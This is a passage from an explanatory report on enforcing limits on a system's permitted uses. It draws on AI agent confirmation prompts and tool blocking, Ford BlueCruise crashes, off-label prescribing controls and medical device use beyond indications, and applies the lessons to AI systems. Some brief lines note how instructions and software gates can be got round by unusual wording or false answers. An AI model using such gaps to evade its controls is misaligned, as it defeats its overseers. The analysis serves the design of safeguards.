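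Later systems asked users for confirmation more reliably before the highest-stakes actions. OpenAI reports that in its test, ChatGPT agent asked before every financial transaction and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. It asked before 91% of all risky actions, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test.

Operator also has a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email. It pauses the work when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. This ensures that somebody is present, but it also makes the user wait while the agent works, and avoiding that wait is much of an agent's appeal.

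### Missing tools and blocked sites

An organisation can go further and withhold the means to do the excluded work. OpenAI blocked Operator from websites that could enable prohibited activities. ChatGPT agent could run code, but at launch OpenAI limited its command line's internet access to requests that download images, certain datasets and related information.

The office assistant that must not delete customer records doesn't need to be trained to refuse if its account lacks permission to delete them. An unusually worded request can get past an instruction but not a missing permission. The restriction also still applies after the developer changes the model.

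Removing a whole tool can block useful work along with the risky subtask. Blocking an agent from a bank's website prevents it from making transfers, but also from checking a balance. A narrower limit inside the tool often blocks less useful work. A refund tool could reject any amount above $50, and a prescription tool could reject any combination of drug and form that isn't on the clinic's list, regardless of the model's assessment of the patient.

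Tools can overlap, so the organisation has to check whether the system can use a general tool, such as a web browser, to do what a withheld tool would have done. Comparing the ledger or the pharmacy's orders with the list of exclusions will reveal any excluded action the system has taken, however it did so.

Restricting a system's actions does not help when the excluded work consists of words. A language model can suggest a diagnosis without any tool, and no restriction on actions would have stopped the advice that Weissman and colleagues observed. Exclusions on advice therefore have to rely on refusals and classifiers, and an organisation should expect them to let more through than exclusions on payments or deletions.

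### A lock on the road, a warning for the driver

Cars show what can happen when a maker writes a limit in the manual but does not build it into the machine. After a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates crashes, found that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot outside the environment it was designed for. Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Tesla relied on drivers to keep to suitable roads. The car checked whether the driver was engaged by sensing force on the steering wheel, and it detected force for a total of 25 seconds during the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

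In 2017 the agency asked six carmakers to add safeguards to stop such systems from operating in conditions they were not designed for. Ford was not among them because it made no comparable system then. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall 2 million vehicles to add safeguards to Autopilot.

Ford's BlueCruise, introduced in 2021, has the kind of lock that the NTSB wanted. Its hands-free mode can start only on highways that Ford has approved and mapped in detail. The agency praised this design because it does not depend on the driver's compliance.

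A lock of this kind also prevents hands-free driving on many stretches of road where it would be safe. Ford says the hands-free mode works on 97% of highways without intersections or traffic signals in the United States and Canada, so the lock mainly affects people who drive on other roads. They can use a second mode that requires hands on the wheel. It can be used on any type of road with visible lane markings, at speeds of up to 113 mph, compared with 80 mph for the hands-free mode.

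Ford instead used warnings to enforce the driver's attention. A camera tracks the driver's gaze, and if the driver looks away from the road for more than five seconds, the car displays a message or sounds a chime. The warnings become more urgent, and if the driver ignores them all, the car brakes.

### Two crashes inside the permitted scope

In February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda at about 75 mph. The Honda had stopped in the middle lane of a highway in San Antonio, and its driver died. The following month, another Mach-E in the same mode hit two stationary cars in a work zone in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, and both of their drivers died. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked.

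The location lock had worked, since both cars were on roads where Ford permitted hands-free driving. The cars failed at a subtask within that scope, slowing down for stationary vehicles. Above 65 mph, their adaptive cruise control was designed not to do this, because at long range its sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and make it brake unnecessarily. Automatic emergency braking was a separate system, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current versions to react with enough confidence at high speed and at night.

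In practice, stopping for a stationary car was therefore excluded from the system's tasks and left to the driver. The owner's manual gave general warnings about the cruise control but did not mention that it ignored stationary vehicles above 65 mph, so even a driver who had read the manual closely would not have known exactly which tasks were left to them.

The warnings did not keep the driver ready to take over in San Antonio. He kept looking at the navigation screen, and he looked at the road for at most 0.4 of the last 5 seconds before the crash and away from it for 14 to 20 of the last 30. The system recorded him as attentive and gave no warning in those last 5 seconds, because a 0.2-second glance at the road reset its timer. He was distracted by the stricter standard of Euro NCAP, a European car-safety rating programme. That standard counts 10 seconds of looking away within 30 as distraction,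 and only a 2-second look at the road resets the clock.

The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. The NTSB found that the camera system could not tell whether a driver was paying attention to the road or to an object in their line of sight. A gaze monitor is a classifier, and this one often missed the behaviour it was meant to catch.

Ford also left limits on speed largely to the driver. It had a feature that reads speed signs and adjusts the cruising speed, but BlueCruise worked without it, and drivers could set it to allow 20 mph over the limit. Even with the feature on, the car could have entered the 45 mph work zone at 65 mph. Ford's map still gave the normal limit of 55 mph for that stretch. A lock based on a map can keep a car off the wrong road, but its map may not include recent roadworks.

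### What the investigators asked for, and Ford's reply

In April 2026 the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to change the gaze monitor in its new vehicles so that it adds up short distractions and detects when a driver is looking at an object such as a phone. It also asked that BlueCruise in those vehicles require automatic emergency braking to be on and allow less speeding, depending on the traffic, the road and what the system can handle. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order them, had three investigations of BlueCruise open at the time.

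Ford replied that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor, according to Noble's *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*. It said it would seriously consider the recommendations. The company added that drivers cannot use BlueCruise above 80 mph, that versions from 1.4 onwards require emergency braking to be on, and that drivers are always responsible for adjusting their speed to the conditions. It also described the system as comparable to those of many other carmakers, according to CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* (2026).

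This reply is partly fair. The change to emergency braking makes a default setting mandatory, as the agency asked. But it would not have saved anyone in these crashes, because emergency braking was on in both cars and did not react. Shepardson reports that the agency's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said the crashes would still have happened with the updated version. On the cars the agency examined, the 80 mph cap applies to the hands-free mode, not to the mode that allows 113 mph.

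The point about alcohol is weaker for San Antonio than for Philadelphia. In San Antonio the impaired driver was in the stationary Honda, and investigators ruled out intoxication in the Ford driver, who knew his car but still failed to watch the road. "No defects" is also compatible with the agency's criticism that the system worked as designed and that the design required too much of the driver.

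### Warning compared with refusing to engage

A car that won't let its driver-assistance system engage prevents an excluded use, while a car that only warns the driver tries to end that use after it has begun. In a study of everyday driving cited by the NTSB, drivers using systems that required hands on the wheel received a first warning for taking them off every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 60 mph. Drivers were evidently not learning from the warnings to keep their hands on the wheel.

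Driver attention is harder to enforce than location, however. A car can establish where it is before the system engages, but a driver who is attentive then may not be ten minutes later. The maker can only keep checking and respond faster or more firmly to lapses, or make safety depend less on attention, for instance by capping the speed at one from which the car can reliably stop by itself. Such a cap would make the system useless on many highways, where other traffic moves faster, and Ford would presumably lose customers to a rival without one. That is one reason the agency wants federal guidelines on maximum speeds for every carmaker.

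Nobody can yet calculate how often drivers exceed these limits. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that BlueCruise passed that mark in autumn 2026. The number of crashes over those miles is uncertain. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an internet forum. The cars did not record whether the speed-limit feature was on, so investigators had to infer it from the speed. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new cars with such systems to record driver alerts and each time the system refuses to engage. A carmaker with those records could count how often drivers try to use the system where it is locked, and how often a second warning follows a few minutes after the first.

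## What off-label prescribing shows about written limits

American doctors often prescribe drugs for uses that the label does not cover, which the law allows. Prescribing is the longest record of how people work when they may lawfully go beyond a permitted scope. Researchers have measured how common off-label prescribing is and how the patients fare. They have also studied what doctors do after a regulator tells them to stop the most dangerous uses, which is closer to what happens when an organisation forbids an AI system to do a subtask.

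### How common off-label prescribing is

Radley and colleagues published the standard American figures in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006). They used a 2001 national survey to study 160 common drugs, sorting each pairing of a drug and a diagnosis by whether the label covered it and how well science supported it. About 21% of use was off-label, and 73% of that had little or no scientific support. Roughly 15% of all use of these drugs was therefore both off-label and poorly supported.

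The average combines drugs with very different off-label shares. The share was 83% for gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, and 46% for heart drugs, excluding those for cholesterol and blood pressure.

These figures are 25 years old, but researchers still cite them because few other studies have measured the whole field. A Canadian study of prescriptions from 2005 to 2009 found a lower off-label share, 11.8%, but 80.9% of the off-label prescriptions lacked strong evidence, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The study counted only new prescriptions from primary care, so its share is not directly comparable with the older one. Off-label use can also be common soon after a drug is approved. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites a finding that it made up as much as 43% of a new drug's prescriptions within six months of approval.

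### Whether patients come to harm

The Canadian study is also the best-known evidence on harm in adults. Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, followed 46,021 patients in Quebec who started 151,305 drugs. The patients' clinics used an electronic record with fields for the reason for each treatment and its outcome, so the researchers could tell whether each use was on-label and whether an adverse event followed.

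Patients had 12.5 adverse events per 10,000 months of on-label treatment and 19.7 per 10,000 months off-label. After adjustment, the risk was 44% higher off-label, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 60%. Off-label uses without strong evidence carried a 54% higher risk than on-label uses. For off-label uses with strong evidence, the estimate was 10% higher, but the interval runs from 12% lower to 38% higher, so there may be no extra risk.

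Patients who get drugs off-label may have more adverse events because they are frailer. Tobias Dreischulte, a pharmacist at NHS Tayside, makes this point in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* and adds that their frailty may be why the drug's trials left them out. The result for well-supported uses is some evidence against this explanation, because those patients were outside the label too. But the frailest patients could be concentrated among the poorly supported uses, where doctors have run out of better options. Adverse events also enter the record only if a doctor notices them. Patients with more continuous care had more recorded events, possibly because doctors notice more in patients they know.

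Even if the whole difference is real, a ban on off-label use would prevent fewer adverse events than the 44% suggests. The published rates imply that off-label treatment made up about 10% of treatment time and 15% of adverse events. If those patients had instead had adverse events at the on-label rate, the total would have fallen by about 5%. A ban on only the poorly supported uses would have had roughly the same effect. Both estimates assume that every patient could have taken an authorised drug that worked as well, but for many patients no such drug existed.

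### Warnings against the most dangerous uses

Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause life-threatening heart rhythm disturbances in patients who had certain other illnesses or took certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA declared the drug contraindicated for these patients and strengthened the boxed warning on the label. The manufacturer also wrote to health professionals.

*Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) compared the years before and after this action, using records from two managed care organisations and a state Medicaid programme (public insurance for people on low incomes). Before the warning, the label would have ruled out cisapride for 26%, 30% and 60% of the people taking it at the three sites. Afterwards the shares were 24%, 28% and 58%. The reductions were also minor among patients who started the drug after the warning, so reluctance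 to change an existing treatment does not explain how little prescribing changed.

The number of people taking cisapride fell by almost 10%, from 24,840 to 22,459. If each site lost users at the same rate, the number of patients at special risk fell by roughly 13% to 17%. That is better than it looks from the percentages, but most of the dangerous use continued.

Doctors who did not know what else a patient was taking can account for only part of it. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication, describes another study of 131,485 cisapride prescriptions written after warnings began to appear on the label. In 3.4% of them the patient was also prescribed a drug that the label ruled out, and in half of those cases the same doctor had prescribed both. (This figure is much lower than Smalley's partly because it leaves out patients whose other illnesses made the drug dangerous.)

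Sales of cisapride eventually ended. Public Citizen's *Letter Requesting Ban on Cisapride (Propulsid)* lists 80 reported deaths associated with heart rhythm problems by the end of 1999. It also lists 23 further reported deaths and cites a March 2000 announcement that marketing would stop. These reports do not prove that the drug caused each death. Ending sales protected patients whom the warning had failed to protect, but it also deprived others of a drug they could have taken safely.

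Other warnings had more effect. *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a US government summary, covers a review by Dusetzina, Higashi and colleagues (2012) of 49 studies of FDA warnings. Some warnings led to large drops in use, and others had a delayed effect or none. When the FDA recommended extra tests, doctors generally prescribed the drug less, while testing rose only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced use in other groups that were not at risk, which is a kind of over-refusal.

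The wording of a warning seems to affect how well it works. British regulators warned doctors in 2004 and 2009 about giving antipsychotics to older people with dementia. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* found much stronger evidence that the first warning reduced prescribing in Scotland than that the second did, and notes that warnings tend to work better when they specify exactly what prescribers should do. This was an observational study of two warnings, so other differences between them could explain the result.

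A warning can also deter beneficial use. After the FDA issued safety warnings about varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, its use in Medicaid fell by 38%. Smokers who do not get the drug may keep smoking instead. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* cautions that the decline may have harmed public health, though the paper's projections of lives lost rely on data from other populations.

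### A gate for fast-acting fentanyl

A gate withholds a drug until someone has met a condition, so it doesn't rely on each doctor to remember and obey a warning. Thalidomide and isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects, and the American programmes for these drugs have required patients who could become pregnant to test negative for pregnancy before receiving them. The test result does not depend on what the doctor believes about the patient.

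The controls on fast-acting fentanyl relied much more on the doctor's word. These lozenges, tablets and sprays are authorised only for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who are already *opioid-tolerant*, meaning they have taken at least 60 mg of morphine a day, or the equivalent, for a week or longer. Any dose could stop the breathing of a patient who is not opioid-tolerant. From March 2012 every prescriber, pharmacy and outpatient had to enrol in a programme, and prescribers and pharmacists had to complete training.

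For *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019), Rollman, Heyward and colleagues obtained 4,877 pages of FDA documents on the programme. In surveys, about nine in ten prescribers knew that the drugs were contraindicated for patients without tolerance. Yet insurance claims from the programme's fourth year showed that 12,916 of 25,322 patients, or 51%, were not tolerant when they received the drug. A year later the share ranged from 35% to 55%, depending on the product. Only about 6% of the prescribers contacted completed the surveys, so the respondents may have been better informed than most, but ignorance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between what prescribers knew and what they did.

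The condition had also become weaker. Doctors originally had to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". After manufacturers and some doctors complained that the requirements restricted clinical judgement, the FDA replaced that statement with one saying that the doctor understood what opioid tolerance meant. A doctor could truthfully sign the new version for a patient who had never taken an opioid.

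The manufacturers were responsible for enforcement, and they earned money from each prescription. Their rules listed prescribing to a patient without tolerance as a violation that could lead to removal from the programme. They reported no such violations and removed nobody for inappropriate prescribing, even after the claims data had shown thousands of cases. The FDA typically took eight to ten months to respond to each annual report, usually with a request for more data. The agency concluded in December 2017 that the programme was not meeting its overall goal.

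The gate may still have had some effect. In *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019) examined claims from 2010 to 2014 under Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older and disabled people. Before the programme, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. This share fell by more than a fifth when the programme began, and then kept falling by about 2% a month. Total prescribing dropped by 27% at once, began rising about a year later, and eventually returned to its earlier level, with fewer doctors writing the prescriptions.

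The share of prescriptions for patients without cancer, 72% over the whole period, did not clearly change. The programme's training materials ruled out this use too, but the label did not make it a contraindication, and the FDA never asked the manufacturers to measure it from claims. The pattern is consistent with the programme mainly affecting the condition its operators were checking. One of the study's authors worked at the FDA, though the finding about cancer does not make the agency look good.

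The 30% and the 51% differ partly because the analyses defined tolerance differently. Fleischman and colleagues accepted evidence of tolerance from any of several periods in the 90 days before the first prescription, while the manufacturers required a week of sufficient opioids immediately before it. Insurance claims can also miss opioids that a patient obtained without using insurance. The FDA asked the manufacturers to validate their method, which would have been easier before the programme began.

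Both percentages give the share of patients receiving the drug who should not have had it. A leak rate would be the share of unsuitable patients who got the drug after a doctor had considered it for them. The two can differ widely. If an AI assistant completes 1,000 jobs and 20 of them are of an excluded type, 2% of its work breaks the rules. But if it received just 25 excluded requests, its leak rate is 80%.

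The FDA tightened its rules in December 2020, requiring doctors to document tolerance with every outpatient prescription and pharmacies to check for changes each time they dispensed the drug, according to its *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* (2024). By September 2024, when the manufacturers chose to stop production, fewer than 150 patients were still taking it, compared with more than 42,000 enrolled at the end of 2016. The new rules may have contributed, but lawsuits and the wider reaction against opioids had also made the drugs less attractive to prescribe and sell.

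### Warnings, reviews and software in Spain

Spain restricted the same drugs in several ways, which allows a rough comparison. García-Sempere, Hurtado and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl*, studied the Valencia region, where doctors were writing about 1,800 prescriptions a week for pain unrelated to cancer. In early 2016, pharmacists spent ten weeks reviewing these prescriptions case by case and discussing them with the doctors. The number of prescriptions immediately fell by about 190 a week, then declined slowly.

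A second review in late 2017 required doctors who wanted to continue off-label treatment to fill in extra forms and obtain the patient's informed consent. Prescriptions then fell by about 25 more each week, but began to rise again soon after the six-week review ended. A national warning letter in February 2018 had no visible benefit. By the end of 2018 doctors were writing about 1,400 off-label prescriptions a week, so the reviews probably had a lasting effect, though a much smaller one than while they were running.

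Doctors could have evaded the reviews by recording cancer pain as the reason for a prescription, but there is little sign that they did. Prescriptions for cancer pain, the authorised use, were already rising before the reviews and did not rise significantly faster afterwards.

From April 2019, the Canary Islands health service's prescribing software required doctors starting a patient on fast-acting fentanyl to link the prescription to an authorised use. Pozuelo, Abdala-Kuri and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022*, tracked wholesalers' deliveries to pharmacies in the province of Santa Cruz de Tenerife. Consumption had stayed flat after the 2018 warning letter, but fell by about a quarter in the 22 months after the software changed. It fell by almost half in the 18 months after July 2021, when Spain began to require a check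 before pharmacies could dispense the drug to new patients. Between 2018 and 2022, annual consumption fell by 55% in the province and 34% in Spain as a whole.

Wholesalers' figures do not include the reason for a prescription, so some of the decline could be cancer patients losing a drug they were entitled to. The province's cancer death rate barely changed, so the need for the drug is unlikely to have fallen by half. The province started with twice the national level of use, and Pozuelo and colleagues think much of that use was probably off-label. They also suggest checking whether doctors moved patients to other opioids, which would reduce the benefit. Still, if every doctor had entered a false reason, consumption would not have dropped.

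### Why doctors leave the label

Some doctors do not know which uses the label covers. In the fifth year of the American fentanyl programme, 18% of surveyed prescribers wrongly believed that the drugs were authorised for chronic pain unrelated to cancer. Other doctors know the label's limits but disagree with them. A year earlier, 106 of 310 prescribers had reported using the drugs for such pain, mainly because the drugs worked, worked fast, or were needed after other medicines had failed. More training would correct the mistaken belief, but it would do little to persuade a doctor who has nothing else to offer a patient in pain.

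Promotion can create prescribing habits that persist after it ends. Some companies have promoted unapproved uses despite a ban. AstraZeneca paid $520 million over its promotion of the antipsychotic Seroquel, according to *How Off-Label Use of Medicines Drives Health Care Use and Disability* (2023) from the think tank ITIF. Becker's Hospital Review's *Drugmakers to discontinue fentanyl ‘lollipops’* cites a report that manufacturers had aggressively marketed fast-acting fentanyl beyond its approved use. Limiting sales visits may be a blunt remedy. ITIF describes a study of academic medical centres that restricted these visits, in which on-label use changed about twice as much as off-label use.

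Gabapentin's manufacturer pleaded guilty in 2004 to promoting it for unapproved uses. The drug has two approved uses in the United States, partial seizures and the nerve pain that can follow shingles, according to *Trends in Dispensed Gabapentin Prescriptions in the United States, 2010 to 2024*. Two decades after the plea, it was the country's fifth most prescribed drug, up from tenth in 2017, as Drug Topics' *Gabapentin Rises to Fifth Most Prescribed Medication in Community Pharmacy* (2025) reports. Illegal promotion alone can hardly explain the recent growth. Doctors may have learned off-label prescribing from each other, or turned to it as they became more cautious with opioids.

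Doctors also get little feedback on whether an off-label treatment works. *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* points out that one prescriber may see too few cases to distinguish a real effect from a placebo effect or a natural recovery. Someone who takes the antidepressant trazodone for insomnia may sleep better within a month, but many people would have improved without it. According to the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research, Americans spend nearly $195 million on trazodone for sleep disorders, although nobody knows how well it works for them. A good trial would cost much less than one year's total spending on the drug, but a company that sells an old, cheap medicine has little reason to pay for one, especially if doctors already prescribe it.

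### When off-label treatment is standard care

Many patients would be worse off if doctors prescribed drugs only as labeled. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates that 50% to 75% of cancer therapies are off-label, and that 62% of children's outpatient visits in one large study led to an off-label prescription. Researchers have often kept children and pregnant women out of trials for their safety, so doctors treating them must either prescribe off-label or withhold the drug.

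The label can also lag behind medical knowledge. *Off-label prescribing for allergic diseases in children* notes that several paediatric guidelines recommend off-label treatments without mentioning that they are off-label. A doctor who follows such a guideline is giving standard care and may not realise that the treatment is off-label. Whether off-label treatment causes more adverse reactions in children remains unclear, because the studies are weak and define "off-label" differently.

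For a child with cancer, the harm of going without an off-label drug can far outweigh the added risk of an adverse event. A ban on all off-label prescribing would often fail the total-harm test in fields such as pediatric oncology, even if everyone obeyed the ban.

A boundary based on evidence would block fewer good treatments than one based on the label. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reviews what happened after China adopted a law that allows off-label prescribing under certain conditions, including that medical evidence supports the use. In one hospital's obstetrics department, the share of inpatient off-label use that lacked sufficient evidence fell from 30% to 9% between the first half of 2021 and the first half of 2022. This is a before-and-after comparison in a single department, so the law may not have caused all of the change. A boundary based on evidence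 also requires someone to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, which is harder than comparing a prescription with a label.

### What carries over to AI systems

Prescribers have years of training and risk a lawsuit or their licence if they harm a patient, yet many still prescribed cisapride and fentanyl to patients the labels excluded. An organisation should therefore not expect much from a written limit on an AI system whose users may have neither that training nor that liability. A patient who asks a wellness chatbot to interpret a blood test has probably never read the chatbot's statement of intended purpose and faces no penalty for ignoring it.

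Doctors are free to prescribe off-label because they can examine the patient, weigh the evidence and follow up. The case for letting AI users leave the permitted scope is weaker because not all of them can do this. An oncologist using an AI system to compare unusual treatments could argue for similar freedom, but a patient using the same system at home could not.

Evidence about off-label drug use also stays useful for longer than evidence about AI models. A drug's chemistry stays the same, so experience with an unapproved use can accumulate until someone runs a trial. An AI developer may replace a model within months, which makes the earlier experience much less useful.

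Excluded uses are easier to measure for AI systems than for drugs. The FDA got its first claims analysis of fentanyl patients almost four years after the programme started, but an organisation that logs each request could count excluded jobs the next day. The log has to include the reason for the request, as the Quebec records did, because the same action can be permitted for one purpose and excluded for another. Someone other than the seller should be responsible for acting on the results.

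Software can also refuse a job until a condition is met, as the Canary Islands' prescribing system did. That system relied on a reason entered by a doctor, whose name was on the prescription. An anonymous user who learns which answer the software accepts can give that answer whether or not it is true. Checking an independent record is safer. The insurance claims that exposed the fentanyl problem contained most patients' earlier opioid prescriptions, so a pharmacy's computer could in principle have used them to check tolerance before the drug was dispensed, instead of relying on a signature.

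A strict exclusion needs a way to allow justified exceptions. *Outcomes of off-label drug uses in hospitals* followed patients at five public hospitals in Catalonia whose doctors had applied to the pharmacy for an off-label treatment. The study included only patients who had consented and whose treatment the hospital's medical director had authorised. The researchers then tracked benefits and adverse effects for up to six months. Similarly, an organisation could let a qualified employee unlock an excluded subtask for a single case, as long as it recorded the reason and later checked the outcome. This would give the employee the AI's help and the organisation evidence on whether the exclusion was still worth having.

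## How medical devices come to be used beyond their indications

The limits on a medical device's use are often measurements, such as the width or angle of an artery, so doctors can go beyond them by a few millimetres or degrees at a time. This drift can expose patients to extra harm or reveal that the limits were too narrow. Two implants, one for the aorta and one for the heart, show both possibilities. The use of imaging software can drift in the same way, possibly without anyone noticing.

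### Stent grafts for aortic aneurysms

An aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst and kill. In open surgery, a surgeon replaces the bulging section with a synthetic tube. In endovascular repair, the surgeon threads a *stent graft*, a fabric tube on a metal frame, through the arteries to line the bulge. The bulge stays in place, so the graft has to seal against healthy artery at both ends. If the seal fails, blood leaks back into the bulge, which can then grow. The manufacturer's instructions therefore limit the length, width and angle of the "neck", the healthy stretch of artery above the bulge.

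The first report of endovascular repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm dates from 1991. By 2006, American surgeons were performing more endovascular repairs than open ones, according to *Two Decades of Endovascular Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair* (Schanzer and Messina, 2012). In three randomised trials, 0.5% to 1.8% of patients died within 30 days of endovascular repair, compared with 3.0% to 4.6% after open surgery, though the difference in survival later disappeared. These trials enrolled only patients whose anatomy met the manufacturers' limits.

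Surgeons did not treat only such patients. *Predictors of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Sac Enlargement After Endovascular Repair* (Schanzer et al., 2011) examined scans of 10,228 Americans treated between 1999 and 2008. It reports that 58.5% of them were outside the strictest limits of any device on the market, and 31.1% were outside even the loosest. The share outside the limits of the device they received probably lies between these figures. A later review, *Endurant Stents in Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair* (2025), mistakenly gives the 42% who met the strictest limits as the share who met their own device's limits.

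The aneurysm grew within five years in 41% of patients, but that figure includes patients within the manufacturers' limits, so it does not measure the effect of ignoring them. The differences by anatomy are more informative. Aneurysms with a neck 28 to 32 mm wide grew at 1.8 times the rate of those with narrower necks, and a neck angle above 60 degrees was associated with roughly double the rate. A neck shorter than 10 mm made no clear difference, although manufacturers also set limits on length.

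Schanzer and colleagues had no information about the patients' other illnesses, and a university hospital's series found growth in only 21% of patients at five years. Growth is also a warning sign rather than an injury. *Aneurysm Sac Expansion After EVAR* (del Río-Solá, Asensio-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), a review of later research, cites one large cohort in which patients whose aneurysms grew by at least 5 mm in the first year had a 31% higher rate of later death. Ruptures were clearly more common only when the aneurysm had grown by more than 10 mm.

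Newer studies that compare patients inside and outside the limits find a smaller effect. *Proximal Instructions for Use Violations in Elective Endovascular Aneurysm Repair* (Ramirez, Govsyeyev and colleagues, 2023) used a national registry of planned repairs from 2011 to 2018. It classed 23% of 5,488 patients as outside the limits, though it could check only the aneurysm's neck. Within two years, 7% of these patients needed another procedure, compared with 5% of the rest. Survival was 97% in both groups, and the aneurysms grew about equally often.

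However, the average follow-up was only 13 months, and the analysis left out patients with no recorded follow-up visit, so it could easily have missed late failures. *Expanding the EVAR Pool with Non-IFU Patients* (2025) followed 248 patients for longer. It also reports more leaks and repeat procedures in patients outside the limits, but no difference in survival over five years. Only 58 of its patients were outside the limits, too few to rule out a moderate difference in deaths.

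### Drug-eluting stents in the heart

A coronary stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery. A drug-eluting stent also releases a drug that helps stop the artery from narrowing again. In randomised trials, drug-eluting stents reduced the need for repeat procedures compared with bare-metal ones, without reducing survival. But Desrosiers, Brown and colleagues (2011) point out in *Extended Outcomes of Complex Coronary Disease in the Drug Eluting Stent Era* that those trials admitted only a restricted range of patients and blockages.

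Doctors soon used the new stents beyond their approved indications. In 2007, two American studies, by Beohar and colleagues and by Win and colleagues, found that about half of use was off-label and that patients treated off-label had worse early results than those treated on-label. These findings seemed to support enforcing the label.

A year later, Marroquin and colleagues compared the two kinds of stent in patients who all fell outside the label. In the first year, those with drug-eluting stents needed fewer repeat procedures and had no higher risk of death or heart attack. If off-label use of the new stents had been banned, many of these patients would probably have received the older kind and needed more repeat procedures. On this evidence the label was too narrow, though one year is a short time to judge a permanent implant.

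### Choosing whom to compare

The 2007 and 2008 studies addressed different questions, and only the later comparison can show whether a hospital should exclude off-label patients. The table gives invented rates of serious complications within a year.

| Patients | New stent | Old stent |
|---|---|---|
| Within the label | 5% | 8% |
| Outside the label | 10% | 15% |

Off-label patients have twice as many complications with the new stent as patients within the label, but they would have even more with the old stent. If a hospital with 1,000 off-label patients banned the new stent for them, their complications would rise from 100 to 150.

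Now suppose the old stent's complication rate for these patients were 7% instead of 15%. The ban would then prevent 30 complications, although the new stent's rates would still be 10% for off-label patients and 5% for on-label patients. The test for an exclusion compares the device's error rate (*e*) with the fallback's (*h*) on the same job, rather than the device's error rates on two different jobs.

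Comparing off-label with on-label patients is still useful for telling off-label patients what to expect. *Absorb® bioresorbable scaffold in “established” versus “off-label” coronary lesions* (2025) covers 3,082 patients who received a stent designed to dissolve, three-quarters of them off-label. Within 30 days, a clot had blocked the device in 1.08% of off-label patients (about 25 people) and 0.26% of the others (about 2), so the fourfold difference is very uncertain. The off-label patients also had more extensive heart disease, and the comparison cannot show how they would have fared with a metal stent.

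*Safety and efficacy analysis of the off-label use of pipeline embolization devices* compares off-label and on-label patients with similar characteristics who received a device for brain aneurysms. The artery narrowed inside the device in 21% of off-label patients and 4.9% of on-label patients, while the treatment closed the aneurysm about equally often in both groups. Matching makes the two groups more alike, but a doctor would still need to know how off-label patients do with another treatment or with none.

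Comparing treatments in the same kind of patient can mislead too, because doctors choose which patients get which treatment. Suppose 800 off-label patients are evenly split between mild cases, with an 8% risk of complications, and severe ones, with a 16% risk, and that the two stents are equally good. If doctors give the new stent to 300 of the mild cases and 100 of the severe ones, and the old stent to everyone else, the complication rate will be 10% with the new stent and 14% with the old, only because the patients who got the new stent were less ill.

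Aneurysm repair shows how hard it is to find a fair comparison. In *Endovascular Repair of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms is a Valid Alternative*, Protto, Hahl and colleagues (2022) compared two groups of patients at a Finnish hospital: 114 who had stent grafts outside their indicated limits and 158 who had open surgery. They found no significant difference in survival after adjusting for age and illness.

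Eight aneurysms later ruptured in the stent-graft group and none in the open-surgery group. If the risk had been the same in both groups, the chance of all eight ruptures occurring in the stent-graft group would have been less than 1 in 1,000. Open surgery has its own dangers, so deaths related to the aneurysm or its treatment are a fairer measure than ruptures alone. The rate of these deaths was 9.6% with stent grafts and 4.4% with open surgery, a difference that could be due to chance.

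The comparison favoured open surgery because the open-surgery patients were eight years younger on average and included people whose anatomy would have suited a stent graft. Protto and colleagues found only one earlier study of the question, by Charbonneau and colleagues. That study used only some open-surgery patients as its comparison and found a death rate about 40% lower after open surgery.

A hospital in Trondheim kept strictly to the limits in the instructions for use and sent more patients for open surgery. *Five-year results of endovascular aortic repair used according to instructions for use* (Unsgård, Altreuther and colleagues, 2019) reports a good general outcome. Results from one hospital cannot show whether the patients sent for open surgery would have done worse with a stent graft, but they suggest that a hospital can enforce such limits without obvious harm.

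### How a limit stretches

A device is first cleared for a narrow use, based on patients whose anatomy suits it. A surgeon may then see a patient whose aortic neck is angled at 62 degrees when the limit is 60. The extra two degrees make no obvious difference, and the patient may be too frail for open surgery. *Endurant Stents* notes that small departures from the indications often do not change a doctor's choice if the graft still seems the best option. If the operation goes well, 65 degrees may seem reasonable for the next patient.

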